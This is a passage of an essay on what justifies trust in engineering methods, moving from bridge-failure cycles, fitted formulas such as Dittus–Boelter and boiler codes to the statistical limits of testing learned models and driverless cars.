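In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker argued that the Tacoma Narrows collapse was one of a series of similar bridge failures. Brady reports that they examined 143 accidents and picked out several in which an established type of bridge had failed in a new way. In each, a factor that had hardly mattered in earlier bridges of that type became critical. They suggested that after years of success, engineers had forgotten the basis of their methods and the "limits of validity" that went with it.

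| Year | Bridge | Type | What became critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Beams buckling sideways and twisting |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of parts in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | Suspension | Motion in the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Plates buckling because of small irregularities and welding stresses |

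The proposed mechanism is plausible because different effects grow at different rates as a structure gets bigger. The steel cantilever from the last section carried about 9 MPa of stress from its own weight, which was easy to overlook beside the 50 MPa from the load. In a bar ten times larger in every dimension, the stress from its own weight would be about 90 MPa, and at 27 times the size, its weight alone would bring it to the yield stress. The equations of mechanics predict this because they include weight, but an effect missing from them can grow in the same way without anybody noticing.

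The cases fit the pattern unevenly. The Dee Bridge fits well. Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering, writes in American Scientist (2004) that it was the longest bridge of its type, and that the government inspector disliked the type but approved the bridge because so many others like it seemed successful. No span of the Tay Bridge, by contrast, went beyond what engineers had already built, and the head of the official inquiry thought the bridge was badly designed, built and maintained. The Quebec Bridge would have exceeded the previous record span by less than 6 per cent, and investigators also blamed a disorganised project. Steel box girders had developed rapidly in the 1960s, as Firth points out in *Learning from history*, so engineers had hardly had a generation to forget their limits.

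The choice of cases is a bigger weakness, because Sibly set out to study failures that came from extending existing methods. His cases therefore can't show how often such extensions fail. That would require counting the successes too, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, whose span was 20 per cent longer than the previous record.

The regular spacing of the dates is weaker evidence of a pattern than it seems. The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that every gap is at least 28 years is about 1 in 1,400. But if 143 accidents were scattered at random over the same period, more than 300 sets of three would pass this test. Sibly and Walker didn't choose their cases for their dates, so this calculation doesn't describe their method, but it shows how easily a long list can produce a regular series.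 They offered the interval only as a point for discussion.

The pattern has been tested in advance once. In 1993 Petroski predicted that the next major failure would come in about 2000 and would probably involve a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported the prediction beforehand. By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Petroski then suggested that two footbridges fitted the pattern instead, one in Paris that closed in 1999 and London's Millennium Bridge, which closed in 2000. Both had swayed alarmingly under pedestrians, but neither had collapsed. In an article for the steel-industry body AISC (2006), he predicted the next failure for about 2030. If a different type of bridge can fulfil the prediction, and a closure counts as a failure, the prediction is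 too flexible to support a 30-year cycle.

Most bridge failures have more ordinary causes. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* describes more than 500 American failures, almost 53 per cent of them due to floods and scour (the washing away of the ground under a bridge's foundations). Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail*, apparently discussing the same data, gives design errors as the primary cause of only 2.6 per cent. These figures mostly concern everyday bridges, so they are weak evidence about record-breaking ones.

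The idea that designers overlook whole kinds of behaviour has better support. The Happy Pontist (2010), in *Failed Bridges*, quotes the engineer Joachim Scheer, who collected many more cases and thought more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of them. He believed the designers had either never considered certain possibilities or been rash. Sleipner A is an exception, since a simple calculation would have exposed the error. The evidence supports Sibly and Walker's warning about neglected effects, but not a timetable for failures or the claim that gradual extension usually ends in disaster.

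### What engineers gain from a known limit

After 1940, engineers began to account for wind-induced motion in ordinary design. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* describes wind-tunnel tests and an advisory board that studied the problem from 1942 to 1954. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 10 m deep and slots in the deck that let air through. Designers still use the deflection theory, but they also estimate the wind speed at which flutter would begin and compare it with the strongest wind they expect at the site.

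| Calculation | What to measure | Error beyond the limit | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pendulum formula | Angle of swing | Grows roughly as θ²/16 | Period too short |
| Euler's column formula | Slenderness and yield stress | More than threefold for the 0.25 m rod | Strength too high |
| Newtonian kinetic energy | Speed | Grows roughly as ¾*v*²/*c*² | Energy too low |
| Static wind calculation | Wind speed and the deck's flutter speed | Sudden, because the swings keep growing | Movement too small |

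With this information, an engineer can check whether a new case is inside the limit, estimate the error if it is slightly outside, and see whether the error makes the design look safer than it is. Many empirical formulas also have a stated range, but a range alone does not give the size or direction of the error outside it.

Measuring a quantity does not help engineers find a theory's limit if nobody knows why the quantity matters. In August 1938, three engineers reviewed Moisseiff's design and noticed that its ratio of width to span was unprecedented. Griggs quotes them as concluding that this "should give no concern", because they thought the deflection theory had proved that only drivers' comfort limited the ratio. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, admitted that he was not qualified to check the design of such a long bridge, but he still recommended that the state consider widening it, partly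 because it was unusually narrow. Condon had no theory of flutter, but his caution about going beyond past experience was better advice than the experts' confidence in a theory they were using beyond its limit.

Knowing a theory's limits does not protect engineers from effects that nobody has thought to include, and neither does testing only for familiar effects. Before the Paris footbridge opened, its builders had 150 people dance on it to a beat meant to reveal whether it would vibrate, but it still swayed on opening day. According to American Scientist, footbridge designers had not allowed for the small sideways push in each step, or for people falling into step to keep their balance once a bridge starts to move. Crowds had already made road bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge engineers had generally treated those cases as anomalies.

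## How much trusted engineering rests on empirical rules?

Engineers often have to design things whose behaviour they cannot calculate from theory, so they rely on formulas fitted to measurements. They have long designed radiators, power-station condensers, drains and concrete beams this way. If their trust in these formulas is justified, physical theory can't be the only basis for justified trust. Theory may still play a part in deciding what to measure and how far the results apply.

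### A formula for heat in pipes

Water flowing through a hot pipe picks up heat from the wall. If it flows fast it is turbulent, meaning full of swirling eddies. The equations of fluid motion still apply, but nobody can solve them for turbulence with pencil and paper, so designers mostly use fitted formulas. One of the best known is the Dittus–Boelter formula. For a fluid that is being heated, it is

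Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8 Pr^0.4

All three symbols stand for pure numbers, without units.

| Symbol | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nu, the Nusselt number | *hD*/*k* | How much better the moving fluid carries heat from the wall than the same fluid would at rest |
| Re, the Reynolds number | *uD*/ν | How strongly the flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity |
| Pr, the Prandtl number | ν/α | How fast motion spreads through the fluid compared with heat |

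Here *D* is the pipe's inside diameter, *u* the fluid's average speed, *k* its thermal conductivity, ν its viscosity divided by its density, and α a measure of how fast heat spreads through it. The designer wants to know *h*, the heat that crosses each square metre of wall per second for every degree of temperature difference between wall and fluid.

Suppose Re is 50,000 and Pr is 5. Then Re^0.8 is about 5,740 and Pr^0.4 is about 1.90, so

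Nu = 0.023 × 5,740 × 1.90 ≈ 251

Water at about 34 °C has a Prandtl number of 5. In a pipe 25 mm wide, it reaches this Reynolds number at about 1.5 m/s, and *h* is about 6,200 W/m² per degree. If the wall is 10 °C hotter than the water, each metre of pipe transfers about 4.9 kW.

BYU's *Internal Flow* gives the range of the Dittus–Boelter formula as Prandtl numbers from 0.7 to 160 and Reynolds numbers above 10,000, in smooth pipes at least 60 times as long as they are wide, with a small to moderate temperature difference. Even within that range, the error can be as high as 25 per cent, according to Nuclear Power, an educational website. If the true value of *h* were 25 per cent lower than the calculated one, the designer would need a third more pipe surface, which she can simply add. Ganguli's review, *Heat Transfer Correlations for Intube Turbulent Flow of Liquids and Gases* (1964, revised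 1981), tested several formulas against a collection of measurements. It recommended a more complicated formula for general use but found a slightly adjusted version of the Dittus–Boelter formula adequate for most designs.

Computers have not made such formulas obsolete. The documentation for COMSOL's pipe-flow software cites fitted formulas for both friction and heat transfer.

The Dittus-Boelter formula also rests on more theory than it seems to, because a physical argument connects it to measurements of friction. Williams (2011), in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*, traces the modern version to William McAdams, and its constant, 0.023, to a formula for friction in smooth pipes. That formula gives a friction coefficient of 0.046/Re^0.2. The Reynolds analogy assumes that the same eddies carry heat and momentum to the wall, so Nu/(Re × Pr) equals half the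 friction coefficient. For a fluid with a Prandtl number of 1, this gives Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8, and the factor Pr^0.4 adjusts the result for other fluids.

### How a few tests cover many pipes

*h* depends on the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density, viscosity, heat capacity and conductivity. An experimenter who tried five values of each of these six quantities, in every combination, would need 5⁶ = 15,625 tests.

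*Dimensional analysis* reduces this number. It relies on the fact that a true physical relation cannot depend on whether people measure in metres or feet. The seven quantities here, including *h*, have units that involve the four basic dimensions of length, mass, time and temperature, so the relation can be rewritten with 7 − 4 = 3 pure numbers, such as Nu, Re and Pr. Nu then depends only on Re and Pr, and testing every combination of five values of each takes only 25 tests.

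The test results also apply to pipes that nobody has measured. Water at 0.15 m/s in a pipe 250 mm wide has the same Reynolds number as the water in the example, so Nu is again about 251 and *h* is a tenth as large. Nu is also the same for any other liquid with a Prandtl number of 5 at that Reynolds number. A heat-transfer textbook from MIT (2024) gives another example, the rate at which a cylinder in a stream sheds whirlpools. About 550 measurements of this rate fell along a single curve when they were multiplied by the cylinder's diameter, divided by the speed of the flow and plotted against the Reynolds number.

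Dimensional analysis would have helped the woman who fitted a cubic to her five pendulums. If the period *T* of a small swing depends only on the string's length *L*, the mass and gravity *g*, then *T*√(*g*/*L*) is the only dimensionless combination of these quantities, so it must be constant. She could have found the constant by timing one pendulum, then predicted 6.3 s for the 10 m pendulum instead of more than seven minutes.

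Dimensional analysis can't tell an experimenter which quantities matter. Morrison (2019), in *Lecture 17 CM3110 Heat Transfer*, starts from the equations for energy, motion and the conservation of mass, which show which quantities to include. An experimenter who leaves out an important quantity will get a neat formula that fails when that quantity changes.

### Why the formula fails for liquid metals

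Some ships' nuclear reactors have used liquid metal as a coolant. Liquid metals conduct heat so well that their Prandtl numbers are usually between 0.001 and 0.01 or a little higher, far below the Dittus–Boelter formula's lower limit of 0.7. For an experiment with molten lead and bismuth in MIT's textbook, a formula fitted to liquid metals gives a Nusselt number of 24. The Dittus–Boelter formula, used outside its stated range, would give about 68 and overestimate the cooling nearly threefold.

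Theory explains this failure. In water, the thin layer of slow fluid next to the wall largely controls the flow of heat, so viscosity matters. In a liquid metal, heat spreads far beyond that layer and viscosity hardly matters, so the Nusselt number depends mainly on the product Re × Pr, from which viscosity cancels. Knowing this gives an engineer a better reason to respect the limit than its appearance in a handbook.

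The formula for liquid metals improved only after better measurements became available. In 1956, two researchers collected fourteen sets of data, set aside those that looked faulty and fitted a curve to the rest. For the lead and bismuth, their curve gives a Nusselt number of about 18. More consistent data from the 1960s led to the later value of 24. The measurements are hard because the temperature differences are so small. In this experiment, the wall was only 4.5 °C hotter than the metal, and the later formula predicts a difference of 3.2 °C. An empirical rule can be no more accurate than the measurements behind it, and long use does not correct an error that everyone has copied.

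### Testing propellers without a good theory

In 1916, theories of the propeller were not accurate enough for aircraft designers to choose a propeller for a new aircraft. Over the next ten years, William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested families of model propellers in a wind tunnel. They varied features such as the pitch (the angle at which the blades bite into the air) and the width and shape of the blades, and recorded thrust, power and efficiency. Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian, describes this work in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990).

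Vincenti calls the method *parameter variation*. He argues that it is a way of producing knowledge in its own right, which lets engineers design without waiting for a useful theory. Dimensional analysis was again essential, because it let designers apply the results to full-sized propellers. For propellers of the same shape, efficiency depends mainly on *V*/*nD*, where *V* is the aircraft's speed, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter.

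A small model cannot match a full-sized propeller in every respect, and the aircraft's body also disturbs the air, so Durand and Lesley compared their results with measurements in flight. By the 1920s, experimenters had found that propellers lose efficiency when their blade tips approach the speed of sound. *V*/*nD* does not include the speed of sound, so designers could not have found this limit in a chart based on *V*/*nD* alone.

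### Why do engineers accept building-code equations?

Structural engineers also rely on formulas fitted to data, such as those for the shear strength of concrete and for how far a steel bar must extend into concrete to grip it. In *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, Naser (2025) argues that these formulas and machine learning both rest on statistics, and asks why engineers who accept the formulas hesitate to accept machine learning.

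Naser gives several reasons why engineers trust empirical formulas but hesitate to trust learned models. The formulas came from laboratory tests and have been through decades of use and professional judgement. Engineers know how they were developed, learn their limits during training, and can see how each variable affects the answer. Long successful use also builds acceptance, which Naser calls "empirical inertia". He thinks the hesitation is partly inconsistent, because some accepted formulas have no better physical justification than a learned model.

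His main example is Abrams' law, which relates the strength of concrete to its water–cement ratio *w*, the weight of water divided by the weight of cement:

strength = *A*/*B*^*w*

For concrete 28 days old, Naser gives *A* as 96.55 and *B* as 8.2, which makes the strength about 34 MPa at a water-to-cement ratio of 0.5 and 27 MPa at 0.6. Extra water weakens the concrete because it leaves pores when it dries. But *A* and *B* change with the materials, and the law fails if there is too little water for the cement to react. For example, at a ratio of zero it predicts that dry powder will have a strength of 96.55 MPa, which is that of very good concrete.

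Naser then used *symbolic regression*, in which a computer searches for a short formula that fits the data. He reports that the resulting formula explained 93 per cent of the variation in strength, against 72 per cent for Abrams' law. The version printed in his paper, 13.64/1.36^*w*, is probably a misprint, because it gives only about 12 MPa at a ratio of 0.5 and hardly changes as water is added. A reader can discover this with a calculator, but nobody could find a wrong number in a large neural network by reading it.

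The paper's other comparison is less favourable to machine learning than Naser suggests. He says that a computer-generated formula for steel tubes filled with concrete predicted more than 1,200 tests better than three national or regional codes, but his own figures give it an average error of 232, compared with 194 for the European code and 203 for the Australian and New Zealand one. It clearly beat only the American code, whose average error was 494. In this case, engineers who preferred the European code weren't giving up accuracy for familiarity.

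### The argument about alchemy

In a 2017 speech accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Google researcher Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy because researchers were using many methods they did not understand. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He agreed that understanding is valuable but argued that useful inventions have nearly always come before their theory. His examples include the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer. He wrote that theorists tend to study simple things until a complicated one becomes important in practice. He compared Rahimi's complaint to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later founded its theory.

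LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, even though it worked in practice.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that "alchemical approaches are important" because they solve immediate problems quickly, and he denied that the main problem was a lack of theory. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would explain the parts of a system to newcomers, since researchers usually discussed whole models at once. Durand and Lesley did something similar when they varied one feature of a propeller at a time. Rahimi and LeCun therefore disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. A field can collect careful empirical knowledge before it has a theory, and Rahimi thought that machine learning was not collecting enough.

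The argument revived in 2023, when VentureBeat published an interview with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist who also called AI alchemy. Gilbert rejected LeCun's historical comparison because he thought engineers had built those earlier inventions on natural science they already understood. For example, he said engineers can use theory to work out how to build a dam of any size.

Gilbert's claim is mostly wrong about the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from mines in 1712, and Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Newcomen's engine depended on earlier discoveries about air pressure and the vacuum, so its makers knew something about why it worked, but they had no theory of heat. A theory that works at one size can also fail at another, as the Tacoma Narrows bridge showed. Gilbert is more convincing when he says that people do not understand large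 language models well. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said something similar in a talk that VentureBeat quotes, explaining that developers build the process that produces the model rather than the model itself.

Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* largely supports LeCun's history. It adds that people built and sailed ships for thousands of years before they had equations for the motion of fluids, but also that alchemy promised far more than it delivered. Researchers have since begun to develop a theory of deep learning, so LeCun may prove right that the theory comes after the technology. But his argument is about whether people should build things before they understand them, not whether anyone should trust those things in the meantime. Steam boilers are a good test of that second question.

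### Steam boilers before and after the codes

Early steam engines worked at little more than atmospheric pressure. By the end of the eighteenth century, decades of experience with them gave a mine owner good reason to expect one to pump water. After about 1800, engineers began to use high-pressure steam, which made engines smaller and more powerful but also made boiler explosions a serious danger.

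A short calculation shows how little the early record could say about the new boilers. In a cylinder of diameter *D* with walls of thickness *t*, an internal pressure *p* produces a stress of

σ = *pD*/2*t*

In a boiler 1.5 m in diameter with plates 10 mm thick, a pressure of 0.01 MPa above the outside pressure, roughly what an early engine used, puts the plates under a stress of 0.75 MPa. At 0.6 MPa the stress is 45 MPa, 60 times as much. If a riveted seam is 60 per cent as strong as the plate, it is then as close to breaking as solid plate would be at 75 MPa. With steel that breaks at 380 MPa, the safety factor is about 5. Decades of safe operation at the lower pressure provide almost no evidence about whether the seam will hold at the higher one.

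This formula comes from the balance of forces, not from the theory of heat engines. Carnot's theory limits how much work an engine can get from heat, but it doesn't predict when a boiler will burst. The steam engine did come before its theory, as LeCun says, but that theory would not have prevented the explosions. To prevent them, people needed to know how strong the plates and seams were, how rust and overheating weakened them, and what pressure the boiler would actually reach.

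Engineers learned much about boiler safety from experiments and accidents. In the 1830s, the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate exploding steamboat boilers. Its researchers tested popular explanations and disproved one of them, that hot iron turned water into explosive hydrogen. An 1852 law required inspections and pressure tests on passenger steamboats. In a pressure test, inspectors fill the boiler with cold water and raise the pressure above its working level. If the boiler leaks or splits, the water does far less damage than steam would.

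These measures did not prevent the steamboat Sultana from exploding on the Mississippi in 1865, after a hurried boiler repair, and killing more than 1,100 people. Boilers on land had fewer rules. In 1905 one exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The likely cause was a crack in a seam, hidden where one plate overlapped another. Massachusetts introduced detailed rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915. The code set rules for materials, seams and safety valves, and required a safety factor of 5. Explosions became much rarer in the following decades, even as working pressures rose, though better steel and inspections by insurance companies also helped.

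A record of successful use could justify trusting a low-pressure engine for the same use under similar conditions, even before a theory explained how it worked. It did not justify trusting a high-pressure boiler, even though most did not explode on any given day. In 1850, passengers who relied on such a boiler usually had little evidence about its plates, its seams or the person in charge of its safety valve. By the 1920s, the owner of a boiler that met the code had much better reasons to trust it, mostly from tests, inspections and records of failure. Doctors have likewise used drugs safely before anyone knew how they worked.

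As with aircraft wings, inspectors still needed some mechanics to know which test was harder than normal use, and designers needed it to know that a wider boiler requires thicker plates. For a learned model, there is often no comparable way to tell which test is harder than normal use.

### How learned models differ from empirical rules

Philosophers of science call models that describe a pattern in measurements without deriving it from theory *phenomenological models*. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that learned models have all four features that philosophers commonly attribute to phenomenological models. Such models start from measurements. Their makers choose a mathematical form for convenience, not to represent a hidden physical structure, and adjust the model to fit the data without a theory to justify each change. People then use the model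 to predict rather than to explain.

The Dittus–Boelter formula has them too, at least roughly. But Termine and colleagues think learned models depend even less on *domain theory*, their term for what scientists know about a model's subject. They contrast learned models with a standard model of epidemics, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. An epidemiologist has to know how infections spread before she can choose those three groups and the rates that connect them. A neural network's developer can choose its general design from the format of the data and let an algorithm set the parameters.

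Termine and colleagues imagine a network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. A developer could retrain it to detect arthritis in pictures of knees without knowing anything about either disease. Medical knowledge still enters through the data, because doctors chose and labelled the pictures, but the developer doesn't use it when building the network. Termine and colleagues accept that some developers use domain theory. The designers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used knowledge of how proteins fold to design its structure. Termine and colleagues claim only that an accurate learned model doesn't need such theory.

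"Accurate" here means accurate on data of the same kind as the training data, which limits what the argument shows about trust. Trust also depends on whether existing evidence applies to a new case. When an engineer applies the Dittus–Boelter formula to a new liquid within its range, the old measurements on water and oil still support her prediction, because dimensional analysis connects the two cases. The developer can reuse the network's design when retraining it on knees, but its success with brains gives a doctor almost no reason to trust what it finds in a knee, so someone has to test it again.

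| | Typical empirical rule | Typical large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fitted parameters | A few; three in the Dittus–Boelter formula | Millions or billions |
| Choice of variables | Engineers choose them, often with the help of theory | Training picks out patterns in raw data, such as pixels |
| Stated range | Limits on a few measurable quantities | Often only a description of the training data |
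| Years of scrutiny | Decades, by many independent users | Often months or a few years |
| Ease of checking | Anyone can work out an answer by hand | People need a computer, but can run many tests quickly |

Of these differences, the number of parameters probably matters less than the choice of variables. A formula with few parameters can still fail outside the data. The cubic fitted to the pendulums had only four and was badly wrong at 10 m. Having few parameters helps mainly because people can see what a short formula does outside the data, as with the heap of dry cement. An engineer can use Re and Pr to tell which pipes are alike for heat transfer, whereas a pattern of pixels may have no meaning that a doctor could use to decide whether two patients are alike.

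Learned models have an advantage in the last row. A heat-transfer laboratory may need days to get a few good measurements, but a developer with enough labelled pictures can test a network on thousands of them in minutes.

Neural networks will not necessarily become as well tested as older empirical formulas over time. The Dittus–Boelter formula has kept nearly the same form since the 1930s, so each new set of measurements has added to the evidence about one rule. But developers often replace or retrain a neural network within a year or two. The new version may be better on average but can make mistakes the old one did not, so experience with the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

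## What can testing alone show about a learned model?

Test results are usually the best evidence developers have about a new neural network. Worden thinks tests show almost nothing about a device that nobody understands. Statistical theory supports a less pessimistic view, but only for some kinds of claim.

### The multiplier again

If a tester drew the 120 pairs for Worden's imaginary multiplier at random from the pairs that people will actually enter, she can put a limit on how often it fails. Let *p* be the share of those pairs that the program gets wrong. The chance that it passes *n* random tests in a row is

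(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 120 and *p* = 2.5 per cent, this comes to 4.8 per cent, and it is smaller for any higher failure rate. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.5 per cent. The 95 per cent means that testers who always reason this way will be wrong at most about one time in twenty. After *n* tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

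This argument uses no theory of the program. The size of the table doesn't matter either, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The same limit would apply to a network with billions of parameters, so Worden's rule that a more complex device needs more testing does not hold for claims about average failure rates. But the tester does need to know which pairs people will enter and how often.

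Worden considers a Bayesian version of this reply in a footnote, in which someone starts with a probability that the multiplier is correct and raises it after each passed test. He answers that the starting probability might be too small for any finite number of tests to bring it near 1. This is a good answer if "correct" means right for every pair. A perfect table is certain to pass 120 tests, and a table with one wrong entry in a million passes them 99.99 per cent of the time, so passing barely distinguishes them. But most users would be happy with either table, and the tests rule out the tables that would harm them. A table that was wrong half the time would have about one chance in 10³⁶ of passing.

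Worden seems to accept averages elsewhere in the paper. He says a neural network in a self-driving taxi is safe if the taxi has better expected safety than human drivers and nobody can sabotage it. Expected safety is an average over journeys, and random tests measure such averages. He adds that the safety argument must cover the whole vehicle, including any controls that can overrule the network.

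### Rare, severe and unfamiliar failures

A failure rate below 2.5 per cent may still be far too high. A business that multiplied 10,000 pairs of numbers a day could get almost 250 wrong answers from a program that only just met the limit.

The limit is also an average over all users. Suppose one pair in twenty includes a negative number. About six of the 120 tests will then involve one, and six passes show only that the failure rate for such pairs is below about 39 per cent. A customer who works mainly with negative numbers has much weaker evidence than the overall limit suggests. The calculation also counts every failure equally, whether the answer is wrong by a penny or a million pounds.

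Random tests offer no protection against someone who looks for failures. If a model is wrong on one input in 10,000, an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Worden is right that a neural network may have unsafe cases very close to ones it has passed, and that people keep finding them. Even without an attacker, the limit established by the test no longer applies if the inputs change afterward.

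Engineers deal with some of these problems by testing under harsher conditions than normal use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why this rarely works for software. A small change in the input can completely change the output, and failures come from unexpected combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. They were writing about conventional programs, but the same difficulty applies to neural networks.

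### How accurate is a test score?

Most learned models fail some of their tests, so a tester usually wants to know how close the measured accuracy is to the true one. Grote and colleagues describe the kind of guarantee that statistics can provide, and the best-known example is a bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If a tester draws *n* cases independently from the conditions of use, then

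probability that the score is wrong by at least ε ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*)

For 10,000 test cases, the margin of error is √(3.69/20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that scores 95 per cent on those cases probably has a true accuracy between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

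Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for any model, whatever its true accuracy. For a model that scores 95 per cent on 10,000 tests, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of only about 0.4 percentage points. If the model passes all 10,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on its failure rate.

Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only before the tester draws the sample. Any particular sample may be unrepresentative and give a misleading score. A large sample makes this unlikely, but the tester can't tell from the score whether it has happened.

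### Reusing a test set

The guarantee also requires that the model was chosen without using the test results. If a developer tests 1,000 models and picks the best, luck probably contributed to its score. The bound can allow for this by replacing ln 40 with ln 40,000, since any of the 1,000 scores could be misleading. The bound loosens much more if the developer chooses each new model after seeing the last result, because a thousand yes-or-no results could lead to any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ final models, and the bound has to cover all of them.

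| Use of the same 10,000 test cases | Guaranteed margin, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| Test one finished model | ±1.4 points |
| Test 1,000 models chosen in advance | ±2.3 points |
| Test 1,000 models in turn, using a yes-or-no result each time to choose the next | ±19 points |

The last figure is a worst case, but a developer can get close to it without learning anything about the task. Suppose she creates 1,000 models that guess at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. By luck, about half of them score slightly above 50 per cent. She keeps those, reverses the answers of the others, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each question. The combined model scores about 60 per cent on the same 10,000 questions but would score 50 per cent on new ones.

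Few developers would do this on purpose, but someone who keeps any small change that improves the score does something similar. So does a research field that competes on one public test for years.

### Why the training data cannot replace the test

Developers would need fewer held-out cases if accuracy on the training data guaranteed some level of accuracy on new cases. Statistical learning theory provides such a guarantee, but it depends on the *capacity* of the family of functions the training algorithm searches (roughly, how easily that family can fit arbitrary data).

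The simplest version counts the functions. If there are *N* of them, ln 40 in Hoeffding's margin becomes ln 40 + ln *N*. A model with four parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2¹²⁸ forms, and with 10,000 training examples the margin is about 7 percentage points. A small neural network with a million such parameters can take 2^32,000,000 forms. Even with a million training examples, its margin is about 333 points, which is useless because accuracy only ranges from 0 to 100%.

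Mathematicians have finer measures of capacity than a count. But according to Grote and colleagues, machine-learning researchers increasingly search families of models with unbounded capacity, for which the theory provides no interesting guarantee. Large networks often do well on new data anyway, and Grote and colleagues call the gap between this success and the theory one of the field's deepest problems. For now, a developer who wants a statistical guarantee for a large network has to get it by testing the network on held-out data.

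### The cost of showing very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than 10,000 tests could show. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, though the requirement did not cover software faults. They don't think this requirement is unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

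If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). This falls to 5 per cent when *t* is about 3/λ, so showing that the rate is below one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 340 years for 1,000 machines.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter case, in which software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would have to run a single copy for more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average would be 114 years.

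Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior opinion about a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, they put the chance that it runs for a further time *t* at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Someone who wants an even chance of a million faultless hours, but can test for only 1,000, must already believe before the test that the system is close to that reliable. In conventional engineering, that belief can come from a well-understood theory, a simple design, small changes to earlier products, and building things stronger than necessary. Theory is therefore especially valuable when failures must be extremely rare, because testing can then add little evidence.

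Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analyse test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated time to the next failure became 3.6 times as long, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only another long test would reveal. The same concern applies to retraining a network, which may change every parameter.

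Another idea is to build several versions and take a majority vote. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for any programmer to handle. Networks trained on similar data probably share mistakes too.

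Testing is more practical for systems that make few decisions. For the ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli assume that the program receives ten inputs a second. If it received only one a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. But testing would still require over 400 million cases, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each.

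*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars rely heavily on learned models to recognise what is around them, and their safety records are among the largest real-world tests of such systems. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States, where there were then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

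| What the cars would have to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths during the test | 275 million |
| A death rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion |
| A death rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion |

The first figure again comes from the rule of three. The last is large enough to give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test driving alone. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

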